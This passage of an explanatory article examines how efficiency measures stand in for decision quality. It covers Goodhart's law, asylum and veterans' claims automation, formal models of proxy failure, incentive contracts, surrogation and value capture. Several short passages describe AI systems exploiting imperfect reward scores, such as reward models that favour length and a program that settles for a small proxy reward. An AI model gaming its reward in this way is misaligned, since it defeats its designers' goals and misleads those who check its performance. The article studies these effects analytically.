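# Efficiency Measures and Decision Quality in Algorithmic Systems: Proxy Capture, Goodhart Effects and Safeguards

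## What does it mean for an efficiency measure to stand in for a good decision?

An efficiency measure tracks how much staff time or money decisions take, or how many are made in a given period, such as the number of cases closed in a month. Public bodies, companies and software developers use these measures to judge algorithms that make decisions or help people make them. The figures cost little to collect and arrive quickly. Finding out whether the decisions were good takes longer, so people often treat a faster or cheaper process as a better one. This can lead to a problem best known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people use it as a target.

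### Goals, proxies and targets

The goal of a decision is what it should achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. For an asylum claim, the goal is roughly to protect people who qualify, refuse those who do not, and treat both fairly throughout. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal. A measure becomes a target once someone rewards people for moving it or trains a program to move it.

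An efficiency indicator is any measure of the speed, cost, volume, savings or computing resources involved in making decisions. A manager who tracks minutes per case to plan next month's staffing is using the number to measure time, not as a proxy for anything else. The same number becomes a proxy when the manager takes a fall in minutes as evidence that the office now makes better decisions, and a target when budgets or a supplier's contract depend on it. Speed can also be part of the goal. A disabled veteran who waits five months for a payment suffers from the wait even if the eventual decision is perfect.

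Decision quality means how far decisions are correct, well reasoned, fair and good in their results, given what the decision-maker knew. Value alignment is a wider idea: how far decisions serve the values of the people they affect and of the people in whose name officials make them. An office can apply a cruel rule with perfect accuracy, and then its decisions are correct but badly aligned. Distortion is the gap between what raises the measure and what serves the goal. (The phrase "metric distortion" also names an unrelated quantity in voting theory, which compares the candidate a voting rule picks with the best one available when voters and candidates are points in a space.)

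### What offices count

Time per case is the indicator closest to daily work. Between May and December 2024, the UK Home Office tested two AI tools with staff who decide asylum claims. One summarises the claimant's interview transcript, which can run past 50 pages. The other finds and summarises official notes on conditions in the claimant's country. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the first tool saved 23 minutes per case, about a third of the time staff spent reviewing transcripts, and the second saved 37 minutes. Staff logged their own cases, so even these figures depend partly on how well they kept their logs.

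Minutes saved per case are easy to scale up to a whole backlog. A Home Office director told the radio station LBC that the two tools together save about an hour a case, and that 90,686 cases were waiting for a first decision. Multiplying the two gives 90,686 hours, or about 44 years of 40-hour weeks without a holiday, which matches the headline figure of 44 years of working time. That total is correct only if staff use both tools on every waiting case and save as much time as the pilot teams did. The Home Office chose those teams because they were available and did not try to make them representative.

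Handling time is different from elapsed time, the number of days between a claim's arrival and its decision. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pays disability benefits to veterans, publishes its average elapsed time. The government-technology news site MeriTalk reported that this average fell from 141.5 days to 80.7 after January 2025. An office can shorten elapsed time by hiring more people, without reducing the handling time for any case.

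Volume is the number of cases an office finishes. The VA, for example, finished a record 3 million claims in fiscal year 2025. This number depends heavily on what the office counts as finished. Britain's immigration inspector found in *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023* that withdrawals made up 22% of all asylum decisions since June 2022. The Home Office counted these claims as "outcomes", though they ended without a ruling on their merits and almost none had gone through a formal quality check.

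Cost per case is an office's spending divided by the number of decisions it makes. Savings are harder to measure because someone has to estimate what the office would have spent without the tool. The Home Office evaluators would not put a value on the savings from the tool they studied until they had a larger sample, the cost of full deployment, and a better idea of what else in the asylum system would have to change.

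The share automated is the proportion of cases that software handles with little or no human work. Government Executive (2026) reported a forecast that a higher percentage of veterans' claims would become eligible for automation, which would make processing faster and reduce staff workload. Computing cost, the processor time or money each decision uses, matters more as offices adopt large AI models. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, notes that generative AI can require significant computational resources.

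### How to tell whether a decision was good

The most direct test of a decision is whether it is correct under the rules. A trained reviewer works through a finished case again and judges whether the decision stands. This is slow, skilled work, so offices can usually do it only for a sample. The Home Office's reviewers did it for some of the pilot cases and found that a similar proportion of decisions stood up with and without the tools. But specialists had checked every interview summary before staff saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the result applies to screened summaries. The 23 minutes cover only decision-makers' time and exclude the time specialists spent checking.

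Accuracy rates also depend on the unit being counted. The VA put its claims accuracy at 94.02%, its best twelve-month figure in two years, and officials gave automation some of the credit. For whole claims the rate was 84%, according to the military news outlet The War Horse. The difference in units could explain a gap of that size, since one claim can contain several conditions that staff decide separately. Suppose a claim covers three conditions and the office has a 94% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. It would then get all three right only 83% of the time. The right figure to use depends on whether the question is about the office's individual rulings or the veteran's whole claim. Some veterans' advocates blame the push for speed for some of the errors, but the recent push cannot be the whole cause, because the rate had been below target for more than a decade.

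A reviewer also finds only what the checklist covers. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) recommended a revised checklist for automated decisions, so that they would get the same scrutiny as claims that staff process in the traditional way. The benefits administration agreed but objected to any implication that the two checklists should be identical, and VA OIG closed the recommendation as implemented in July 2026. Staff complaints can point to errors that are hidden in a percentage. Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*, reported that VA employees blamed mistakes that can delay or deny benefits on a tool for speeding up claims review. Such complaints can locate a fault, but they are a poor guide to how common it is.

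A second way to judge a decision is by its later outcomes, such as whether the patient recovered, the borrower repaid or the child came to harm. These are often closest to the goal, but they can take years to appear. They are also incomplete. A lender, for example, doesn't learn whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Outcomes also depend partly on luck, so a careful decision can turn out badly.

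A third element of a good decision is the reasons for it. A claimant who loses should be able to learn why, and a decision can reach the right result on grounds that make no sense. Judging the reasons requires reading them case by case. AI summaries complicate this because they may shape what a decision-maker notices. EIN, a British immigration-law information service, reported on a legal opinion that raises this concern about the Home Office tools. According to the opinion, the department could breach its legal duty to find out enough before it acts (the duty of inquiry) if it does not properly assess the tools' accuracy, their effect on the quality of decisions, the risk of bias, and whether a method without AI would save as much time.

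Assessing fairness between groups means checking whether similar people get similar decisions and whether errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. An office may handle thousands of cases but only a dozen from a given country, which can be too few for a reliable comparison. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality in its summary pilot, but it had too few cases to test every characteristic.

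The rate of reversals on appeal is an imperfect measure of error, though it has the advantage that an outsider judges the decision. It covers only decisions that people appeal. It misses wrong refusals that claimants are too ill, too poor or too discouraged to fight, and it misses most mistakes in claimants' favour because hardly anyone appeals against them. Appeals are also slow, and some succeed on evidence that the first decision-maker never had.

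All five take longer than reading the number of minutes from a log, and each misses something. This is the argument for mixed evaluation, which means judging decisions by both numerical measures and qualitative review of individual cases.

### An invented example

In this invented example, an office decides 1,000 claims at 60 minutes each. It buys a tool that cuts the time to 40 minutes. Wrong decisions rise from 5% to 8%, and each one takes staff 12 hours to correct.

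| | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent deciding | 1,000 | 667 |
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 80 |
| Hours spent on corrections | 600 | 960 |
| Total hours | 1,600 | 1,627 |

The tool saves 333 hours of deciding, but the 30 extra errors take up 360 hours, so the office loses 27 hours overall, not counting the harm to the claimants. Meanwhile, managers see on the dashboard that time per case has fallen by a third. If the error rate were below the break-even point of about 7.8%, the tool would save the office time, even though more decisions would be wrong than before.

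The table assumes that the office finds and corrects every mistake. If it finds only half of the extra errors, corrections take 180 hours, the office saves a net 153 hours, and 15 more people are left with a wrong decision that nobody will fix. Counting the office's hours more completely would not reveal these wrong decisions, because the office spends no time on errors it doesn't find.

The rise in errors would also be hard to detect. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of catching the change), reviewers would have to check about 1,060 decisions made with the tool and as many made without it to detect a rise from 5% to 8%. The Home Office's pilot of the summary tool logged 334 cases in the test group and 95 in the comparison group, and reviewers checked only a sample of those. Finding no difference in quality in a sample that small is weak evidence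 that there was none.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The example does not depend on bad faith, or even on a target. Goodhart's law and Campbell's law concern what happens when people then come under pressure to change the number.

Goodhart's law began as a joke about monetary policy. In 1970, at the Bank of England, Goodhart estimated how much money people in the UK would hold at given levels of income and interest rates, and found a relationship that looked quite stable. The Bank used this as one argument for replacing direct limits on bank lending with reliance on interest rates, a change it made in 1971. Banks then competed for deposits by paying much better rates, and in 1972 and 1973 the broad measure of money that the Bank watched grew far faster than the relationship predicted. A narrower measure continued to behave as before. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalled noticing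 the same thing across most developed countries: the relationship that broke down worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator. He made the point in what he called a "jocular footnote" for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the wording that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control.

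The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar view in a different way, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that he arguably did so first. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* in Hungary in May 1974 and published it in December 1976. Campbell claimed that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it become, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" the activity it was supposed to track. One of his cases was an employment office. When managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled, staff held quick, ineffective interviews. When managers counted job placements instead, staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

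The sentence most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." comes from the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. She wrote it in a paper on the auditing of universities, *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), building on Keith Hoskin's work on accountability from a year earlier. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes between students less well as everyone comes to expect one. Her version is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it is also stronger because it drops his "tend to", and many targets remain somewhat informative. How far a target degrades depends partly on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a person, organisation or program searches for ways to raise the measure. Formal models describe several separate ways in which the damage can happen.

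Three more terms describe what people and organisations do under that pressure. Gaming is deliberately raising a measure by means that do not serve the goal, as when a caseworker closes a difficult file and reopens it under a new number. Surrogation is treating a measure as if it were the thing measured, a psychological slip that researchers have studied in experiments. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2019) gives the example of employees who come to believe that their job is to maximise survey scores rather than to serve customers well. Proxy capture occurs when people run a decision process to satisfy its proxy and no longer check the proxy against the goal. The office with the 1,000 claims would reach that state if it stopped reviewing finished cases, because its managers would still know about the 40 minutes but could not learn about the 8%.

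## Why can optimising a proxy harm the goal behind it?

A proxy can track a goal well for years and then fail once people start to optimise it. Manheim and Garrabrant sorted these failures into four variants, which they called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. The variants often occur together, and an office that decides claims can face all four.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

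Regressional Goodhart comes from error in the measure. Suppose an office scores each claim on how well it suits quick approval, and approves the top scorers without a full review. Some of those claims are as strong as they look, but others scored high because the software misread a document in the claimant's favour. The approved claims are therefore weaker on average than their scores suggested. This happens even if nobody cheats, and only a perfect measure would avoid it.

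Extremal Goodhart appears when optimisation pushes a measure outside the range in which people observed it. An office might find that its staff decide claims as accurately in 40 minutes as in 60. A manager who then sets a 10-minute target is relying on a pattern that nobody has seen at 10 minutes. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of the problem. In the first, people have fitted too simple a formula. For example, accuracy may follow a curve that looks flat between 40 and 60 minutes but is steep below 20. In the second, the relationship itself changes, as when staff no longer have time to open the interview transcript. Because such changes can be sudden, *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems in AI, treats extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind.

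Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a proxy that correlates with the goal, but does so in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Good decisions leave fewer claimants wanting to appeal, so a low appeal rate tends to go with good decisions. If the office makes the appeal form longer, appeals fall but the decisions stay the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a scoring program may learn to favour length. If it does, choosing answers by its scores yields longer answers that are no better.

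A sensible reform can also produce a causal effect. If an office trains all its caseworkers to the same high standard, their decisions and scores both improve. The remaining differences between their scores are then mostly noise, so managers can learn less from ranking the caseworkers.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with aims of their own. Claimants' representatives may learn which phrases raise the approval score and put them in every application. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect when the organisation creates the motive by paying for the measure. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred snakes to collect the money. A contractor who earns a fee per decision might likewise split one claim about three medical conditions into three claims.

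### Selection when errors are ordinary

The regressional case is simple enough to work out in full. Let G be the good the office does by approving a claim quickly, compared with the average claim. G is zero for an average claim and negative for one that really needed a full review. The office cannot see G. It sees a score M, which is the sum of G and an error e:

M = G + e

We assume that G and e are independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other, and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero. Var is variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.

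The quantity of interest is E[G | M = m], the average value of G among claims that score exactly m. Under these assumptions it is a straight line through zero, so it equals k × m for some constant k. To find k, use the fact that the part of G that the line leaves unexplained, G − kM, must have no covariance with M:

cov(G − kM, M) = 0, and therefore k = cov(G, M) / var(M)

Because G and e are independent, cov(G, M) is just var(G), and var(M) is var(G) + var(e). Substituting these gives

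E[G | M = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(e))

If the goal and the error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a claim that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and the other 2 points are error. If the error has three times the variance of the goal, the fraction is one quarter, and the same claim is worth 1 on average.

Selecting claims by score still helps here, but less than the scores suggest. With both variances equal to 1, the top 1% of claims by score have an average G of about 1.9. An office that could pick the top 1% by G itself would get about 2.7. Stricter selection by score keeps raising average G, but by only half a point for each extra point of score.

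An office that knows the two variances can shrink every score by the right fraction, which is why *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat. Shrinking corrects the office's expectations but does not recover the lost value. If every score has the same error variance, halving them all leaves the ranking unchanged, so the office approves the same claims. The correction changes which claims the office approves only when some scores are noisier than others, because it shrinks the noisier scores more.

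### Why extreme errors matter

The result changes when the distribution of errors has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are less rare. A normal distribution has a light tail, so an error above six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one above three. Power-law distributions have heavy tails. If the chance of an error above a given size falls with the cube of that size, doubling the size makes the error only eight times rarer.

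In this invented example, keying slips are a crude stand-in for heavy-tailed error. An office scores 10,000 claims whose true merit is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each score equals the claim's merit, except in 10 random claims, where a slip adds 10 points. The office then keeps only the highest-scoring claims.

| Claims kept | Average merit |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.50 |
| Top 1,000 | 0.95 |
| Top 300 | 0.97 |
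| Top 100 | 0.95 |
| Top 20 | 0.75 |
| Top 10 | 0.50 |

Selection works very well until the office becomes so selective that slips make up a large share of the claims it keeps. When it keeps only the top 10, all 10 are slips, and the result is no better than choosing claims at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how the result depends on the tail of the error. They considered a goal spread evenly from 0 to 1, as merit is in the table. With an exponential error, whose tail is heavier than a normal's but lighter than a power law's, the average goal value rises to a plateau, after which more selection neither helps nor harms. With a power-law error, the average rises, then falls sharply to where it would have been without any selection. During the fall, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers,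 so a higher score there predicts a lower goal value.

They also gave a rough guide to how selective one can safely be when errors have heavy tails. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping fewer than about 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are not general thresholds. In one of their settings, where the goal also had a heavy tail, serious problems began only at around the top one in four million. When the goal's tail was sufficiently heavier than the error's, the measure became an excellent guide at the extreme, because a very high score then usually meant a very valuable case.

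*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general versions for a decision-maker who accepts every case scoring above a threshold and keeps raising that threshold. Suppose the proxy's error is independent of the goal. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value of the accepted cases grows without limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the goal's, that average falls back to the average for all cases, which the paper calls "catastrophic Goodhart". The paper also cites measurements from language-model training in which heavy optimisation of an imperfect score made the true results worse.

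"Catastrophic" here means losing the whole benefit of selection. A threshold can leave an office worse off than picking at random only if the error depends on the goal. If the error is independent of the goal, a better case always has at least as good a chance of clearing the threshold as a worse one.

Fraud shows how that could happen. Honest claims might score within a moderate range. Most fraudulent ones score badly, but a few have flawless forged documents and score higher than any honest claim could. The claims at the top are then mostly fraudulent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that in an effect of this kind, the average goal value can fall without bound as selection tightens. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so the measure looks equally reliable for good and bad cases by those two standard checks. But the error has the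 heaviest tails in the worst cases, so extreme selection favours them.

They simulated a recommendation system and scored 100,000 candidate algorithms with a measure that underestimated how far users' tastes would drift towards whatever the system had already shown them. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true user satisfaction, yet the algorithm that scored highest on it had a true satisfaction score of 986, less than 2% of the best algorithm's 56,539.

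Harm does not even require heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the normal case without assuming independence. Writing c for cov(G, e), the fraction in the formula above becomes

(var(G) + c) / (var(G) + var(e) + 2c)

When c = 0, the fraction is the same as in the earlier result. It turns negative when c is below −var(G), which can happen only if the error varies more than the goal. With invented values of 1 for var(G), 4 for var(e) and −1.5 for c, the fraction is −0.25. A claim that scores 4 is then worth −1 on average, worse than a claim picked at random.

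Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case by assuming that the goal varies more than the error. Under that assumption, the average goal value keeps rising as selection tightens, even though the correlation between measure and goal among the selected cases falls to zero. They call this "benign" Goodhart. A weak correlation among top scorers is therefore poor evidence that optimising the measure is harming the goal. In the earlier example with equal variances and independent errors, the correlation is 0.71 across all claims and only about 0.30 within the top 1%, yet selecting that 1% was still worthwhile.

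### Paying people for the measure

Selecting cases by a proxy doesn't change the cases, but paying staff and suppliers according to a measure changes what they do. Economists study this with principal-agent models, in which a principal (here the office) pays an agent (a caseworker) whose effort it cannot observe directly. Early models gave the agent one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several, some easier to measure than others. A bonus then affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work. Their leading example was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

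The economist George Baker made it possible to calculate the quality of a performance measure. His paper *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes measures by their distortion and by the risk that random variation in them imposes on the person whose pay depends on them. Gibbons (2001) set out a simple version of the model in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*. The version below leaves out random noise, which averages to zero and does not affect the choices of a worker who is indifferent to risk.

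A caseworker chooses an amount of effort a₁ to put into speed and an amount a₂ to put into accuracy. The value of the work to the office, y, and the measure, p, both depend on these efforts:

y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂
p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

Each unit of effort on the first task creates f₁ units of value and raises the measure by g₁. For the second task, the amounts are f₂ and g₂. Pay is a salary plus b × p, where b is the bonus rate. The burden of effort on the caseworker is ½a₁² + ½a₂², so each extra unit of effort on a task is more tiring than the last. The caseworker adds effort to each task until the extra bonus no longer outweighs the extra burden, which happens at a₁ = b × g₁ and a₂ = b × g₂.

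The office wants the bonus rate that makes the surplus, meaning value minus the cost of effort, as large as possible. Putting the caseworker's choices into the surplus and maximising it gives

b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (|f| / |g|) × cos θ

Here f and g are arrows on a chart with speed on one axis and accuracy on the other, |f| and |g| are their lengths, and θ is the angle between them. One arrow points towards what creates value and the other towards what raises the measure, so θ quantifies the distortion. At 0 degrees the cosine is 1 and the measure rewards the right mix of effort. At 90 degrees the cosine is 0 and the best bonus rate is zero. At the best bonus rate for a given angle, the office gets a share of the attainable surplus equal to the square of the cosine.

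Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of effort creates 1 unit of value when it goes into speed and 3 when it goes into accuracy, but the measure records only speed. Then f = (1, 3) and g = (1, 0). The length of f is √10, or about 3.16, so the cosine is 1/3.16, or about 0.316. The best bonus rate is 1. At that rate, the caseworker puts 1 unit of effort into speed and none into accuracy, which creates 1 unit of value at a cost of 0.5, for a surplus of 0.5. If the office could observe and reward effort directly, it would ask for 1 unit on speed and 3 on accuracy, which would create 10 units of value at a cost of 5, for a surplus of 5. The best speed bonus therefore yields 10% of the attainable surplus.

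| What the measure records | Cosine | Share of attainable surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Speed only (1, 0) | 0.316 | 10% |
| Speed and accuracy, equal weight (1, 1) | 0.894 | 80% |
| Accuracy only (0, 1) | 0.949 | 90% |
| Speed and accuracy in proportion to value (1, 3) | 1 | 100% |

In this example, even a badly weighted measure of accuracy is worth far more than a perfect measure of speed. No bonus rate for speed can make up for the lack of an accuracy measure, because a higher rate only increases speed.

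Gibbons notes that Baker used the model to show that, contrary to a common belief, a measure can correlate closely with value and still be a poor performance measure. Two quantities can move together because the same outside events affect both. A company's yearly earnings and its share price both rise in a boom, yet a manager whose pay depends on earnings may neglect long-term investments. In a claims office, an influx of simple cases could raise speed and accuracy at the same time. Managers might then conclude that the two go together, although paying staff for speed would not improve accuracy.

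### When a small gain becomes a loss

The speed bonus in this example is nearly useless, but it does no harm. Without it, the caseworker makes no effort and the surplus is zero. The bonus raises the surplus to 0.5 and leaves effort on accuracy at zero. It does no harm because, as Gibbons points out, this cost formula rules out two tasks competing for the same attention, so working faster never makes it harder to be careful.

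Suppose a caseworker on a flat salary willingly supplies 4 units of attention a day and divides them as the manager asks, 2 for speed and 2 for accuracy. If each unit is worth 1 when spent on speed and 3 when spent on accuracy, the day's work is worth 2 + 6 = 8. If the office then adds even a small bonus for speed, and the caseworker cares only about pay, all 4 units go into speed. The day's work is then worth 4, half as much as before, although the office pays more for it.

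Holmstrom and Milgrom derived the general condition. Let B₁ be the value of a little more effort on the measured task and B₂ the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. Let C₁₂ be how much extra work on the measured task raises the cost of a further unit of work on the other, and C₂₂ how quickly the unmeasured task becomes costly by itself. If people do some of both tasks, the best bonus has the same sign as

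B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

When the tasks do not compete, C₁₂ is zero and a bonus for speed is worth paying. With values of 1 for speed and 3 for accuracy, the best bonus falls to zero once C₁₂ reaches a third of C₂₂. Beyond that point any reward for speed is harmful, and in principle the office should pay people to slow down. If effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the case for a bonus is stronger. For example, a caseworker who learns the rules thoroughly may become both faster and more accurate.

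They also proved that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when one task can be measured well. This holds when the work is worthless without the unmeasured task and workers can freely shift attention between tasks. Their example was home renovation, where contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Paying for punctuality could lead the contractor to neglect detail, which the homeowner cannot measure. The proof assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. If they will not, a fixed wage gets the employer very little work.

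A measure can also cause harm without any competition for attention, by penalising careful work. Minutes per case does this, because every extra check adds minutes. If a unit of effort on accuracy lowers the measure as much as a unit on speed raises it, then g = (1, −1). The angle between f and g is then more than 90 degrees, and each unit of bonus lowers value by 2, because staff cut back on checks they would otherwise have made.

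Bonuses can still work. Gibbons cites a firm that installs car windscreens, whose output rose after it switched from salaries to payment per windscreen. That job is narrow and easy to monitor, so the measure covers most of what the firm wants. Deciding disability claims is much less suited to this kind of payment.

### Goals with parts that the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked what happens when an optimiser pursues without limit a goal that its designers described incompletely. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one attribute means reducing another. The proxy includes only some of the attributes.

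Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, even though the proxy doesn't penalise it. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so it would not yet have settled.

This alone does not make the outcome bad overall, since the gains might outweigh the losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated the trade-off with a content-recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. An office can face the same trade-off. Suppose its attributes are speed, low cost, accuracy and fairness, that total value is their sum, and that their squares cannot add up to more than 100. With invented starting values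 of 3, 3, 6 and 6, the office has a total of 18. It then optimises speed and low cost alone. As it shifts resources evenly from accuracy and fairness to speed and low cost, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes stand at 5, and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the office ends with about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of 14.1.

The early improvement is real, and an office that stopped at 20 would be right to call its programme a success. But the proxy keeps rising smoothly, from 6 to 10 to 14.1, so the office can't tell from the proxy when the total begins to fall.

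In this example the loss stops at 14.1 because accuracy and fairness cannot fall below zero. The second theorem covers cases where they can fall much further. It requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, when each further gain in speed is worth less or requires giving up more than the one before. Under that condition, for any level of total value, however bad, fully optimising the proxy will push total value below that level if some omitted attribute can fall low enough. This holds whichever attributes the designers include, as long as they leave at least one out, and whatever method the optimiser uses. The condition is also necessary, because without it some incomplete proxies can be fully optimised while total value repeatedly returns to an acceptable level.

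Several of these assumptions are strong. The optimiser must push the proxy as far as it can go, and nobody may change the proxy or switch the optimiser off meanwhile. The optimiser must also be able to reduce the attributes the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if those attributes stay fixed and the proxy correctly measures the value of the rest, every increase in the proxy increases total value. An office with a legal minimum standard for accuracy falls between these two cases, depending on how well the standard is enforced.

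A proxy can also do serious damage by giving even a small reward for a step towards the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a program that can wait in an intermediate state or move on to the state that carries the real reward. If it moves on, it then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy is correct except that it also gives a twentieth of the real reward for being in the intermediate state. A program that maximises its average reward then stays there permanently, because collecting the small reward steadily gives a higher average than collecting the real one rarely. A claims office would have a similar incentive if it earned a little credit for every interview and a lot for every sound decision, and sound decisions took long enough to reach.

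### The limits of the models

An office needs the variance of the goal and of the error to use the selection formula. Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that in real settings people can observe neither. An office can estimate them for ordinary cases by carefully reviewing a sample, but it can easily miss extreme errors. In the table of keying slips, a reviewer who checked 200 claims at random would have about an 82% chance of finding no slips, while checking the 20 highest scorers would reveal all 10 slips. Even that check covers only the current level of selection and the current ways of producing a high score.

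There is little evidence on how heavy the tails of the error are in real systems. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, programs that score a language model's answers in place of a human judge. The scores looked light-tailed in most of the tests, and one test was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring for those two models, but light-tailed scores do not guarantee light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues' proof that selection keeps helping also assumes that the error is independent of the goal, which they think is probably false in real systems.

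The incentive models have the same gap. The angle between f and g depends on how much accuracy is worth compared with speed, and the values of 3 and 1 above are invented. An office could estimate how strongly its tasks compete by changing a bonus and measuring the effect on both tasks, but only if it could already measure the task that the bonus leaves out.

Most of the theorems also describe what happens when optimisation continues forever, whereas real organisations stop at some point. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance and conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a fixed limit on optimisation. That premise is well supported, because finding the breaking point would require the knowledge of the goal that the proxy replaces. They also suggest that serious harm is plausibly the default under strong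 optimisation. The theorems do not establish this for any particular system, because its breaking point may lie beyond any optimisation pressure that an office or a program will ever apply.

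## How do people and organisations come to serve the measure?

The incentive models assume that workers can tell the measure from the goal and follow the measure because they are rewarded for it. Some people do this, and a few also falsify the numbers. Others confuse the measure with the goal, or come to want a high number for its own sake. Researchers have found such behaviour in companies, hospitals and schools where no algorithm made the decisions.

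### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Surrogation does not require bad intent. A manager who equates survey scores with customer loyalty may choose a project that raises the scores over one that would keep more customers, and believe that this choice carries out the company's strategy.

How managers are paid affects how readily they make this slip. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in translation*, predicted that managers would surrogate less when their pay depended on several measures of the same strategic aim, and two experiments supported the prediction. This is probably because several measures sometimes conflict. If survey scores rise while repeat orders fall, the manager is reminded that neither number is loyalty itself.

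Choi, Hecht and Tayler found in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) that managers who helped choose the strategy also surrogated less. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it had no such effect, which surprised the researchers. Consulting staff about a strategy and then deciding without them may therefore not offer the same protection.

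A later paper, *Surrogation*, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to cause surrogation, even without a bonus, and gave evidence that treating the measure as the goal takes less mental effort. This helps to separate surrogation from self-interest. A manager may chase a survey score for a bonus while knowing that the score isn't loyalty, but would have much less reason to chase it without the bonus. The finding also means that an office can't get rid of surrogation just by abolishing performance pay.

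These experiments are good evidence that surrogation happens and that pay and involvement change its strength. They give little evidence of how many bad decisions it causes in a working office, where it can look the same as gaming to an observer. The difference matters for the remedy, because reminding people of the goal might help those who have lost sight of it, but those who game the measure deliberately already know the goal.

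### Adopting the measure as a value

A person can also understand a measure correctly and still end up living by it. *Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), describes a couple who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, on a long European holiday with a friend. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than their friend's company.

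Nguyen calls this value capture. A person with rich and subtle values enters a social setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate their practical reasoning. Examples include likes on social media, citation rates, school rankings and grade averages.

A manager who surrogates still wants loyal customers but is wrong about what the score shows. Value capture changes what a person wants, so correcting their beliefs about the measure may achieve nothing. It also differs from proxy capture, which is a state of a decision process. An office can keep serving its proxy even if all its staff privately care about the goal.

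According to Nguyen, people are vulnerable because crisp expressions of value have an advantage, both in private reasoning and when people justify themselves to others. A caseworker can prove in one line that she closed 40 files. Showing that she dealt patiently with a confused claimant takes much longer, and her manager may not be convinced. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen adds that a person's values may still be developing when the simplified version takes over. If so, new recruits may be at particular risk, since they learn what good work is from the dashboard.

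One objection to value capture applies even when the metric is accurate. Nguyen argues that working out exactly what one values is a core part of self-government, and that captured people leave this work to whoever designed the metric. They take their values "off the rack" and no longer adjust them in the light of their own experience. A defender of metrics could reply that a ready-made value is sometimes better than the one it replaces. An inactive person who starts to care about steps may be healthier and happier for it. Nguyen's account can allow for this, because the objection is that people stop adjusting their values, and that loss can be worth accepting. Nguyen relies on examples and reasoning, and does not estimate how common value capture is.

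### Targets in the English health service

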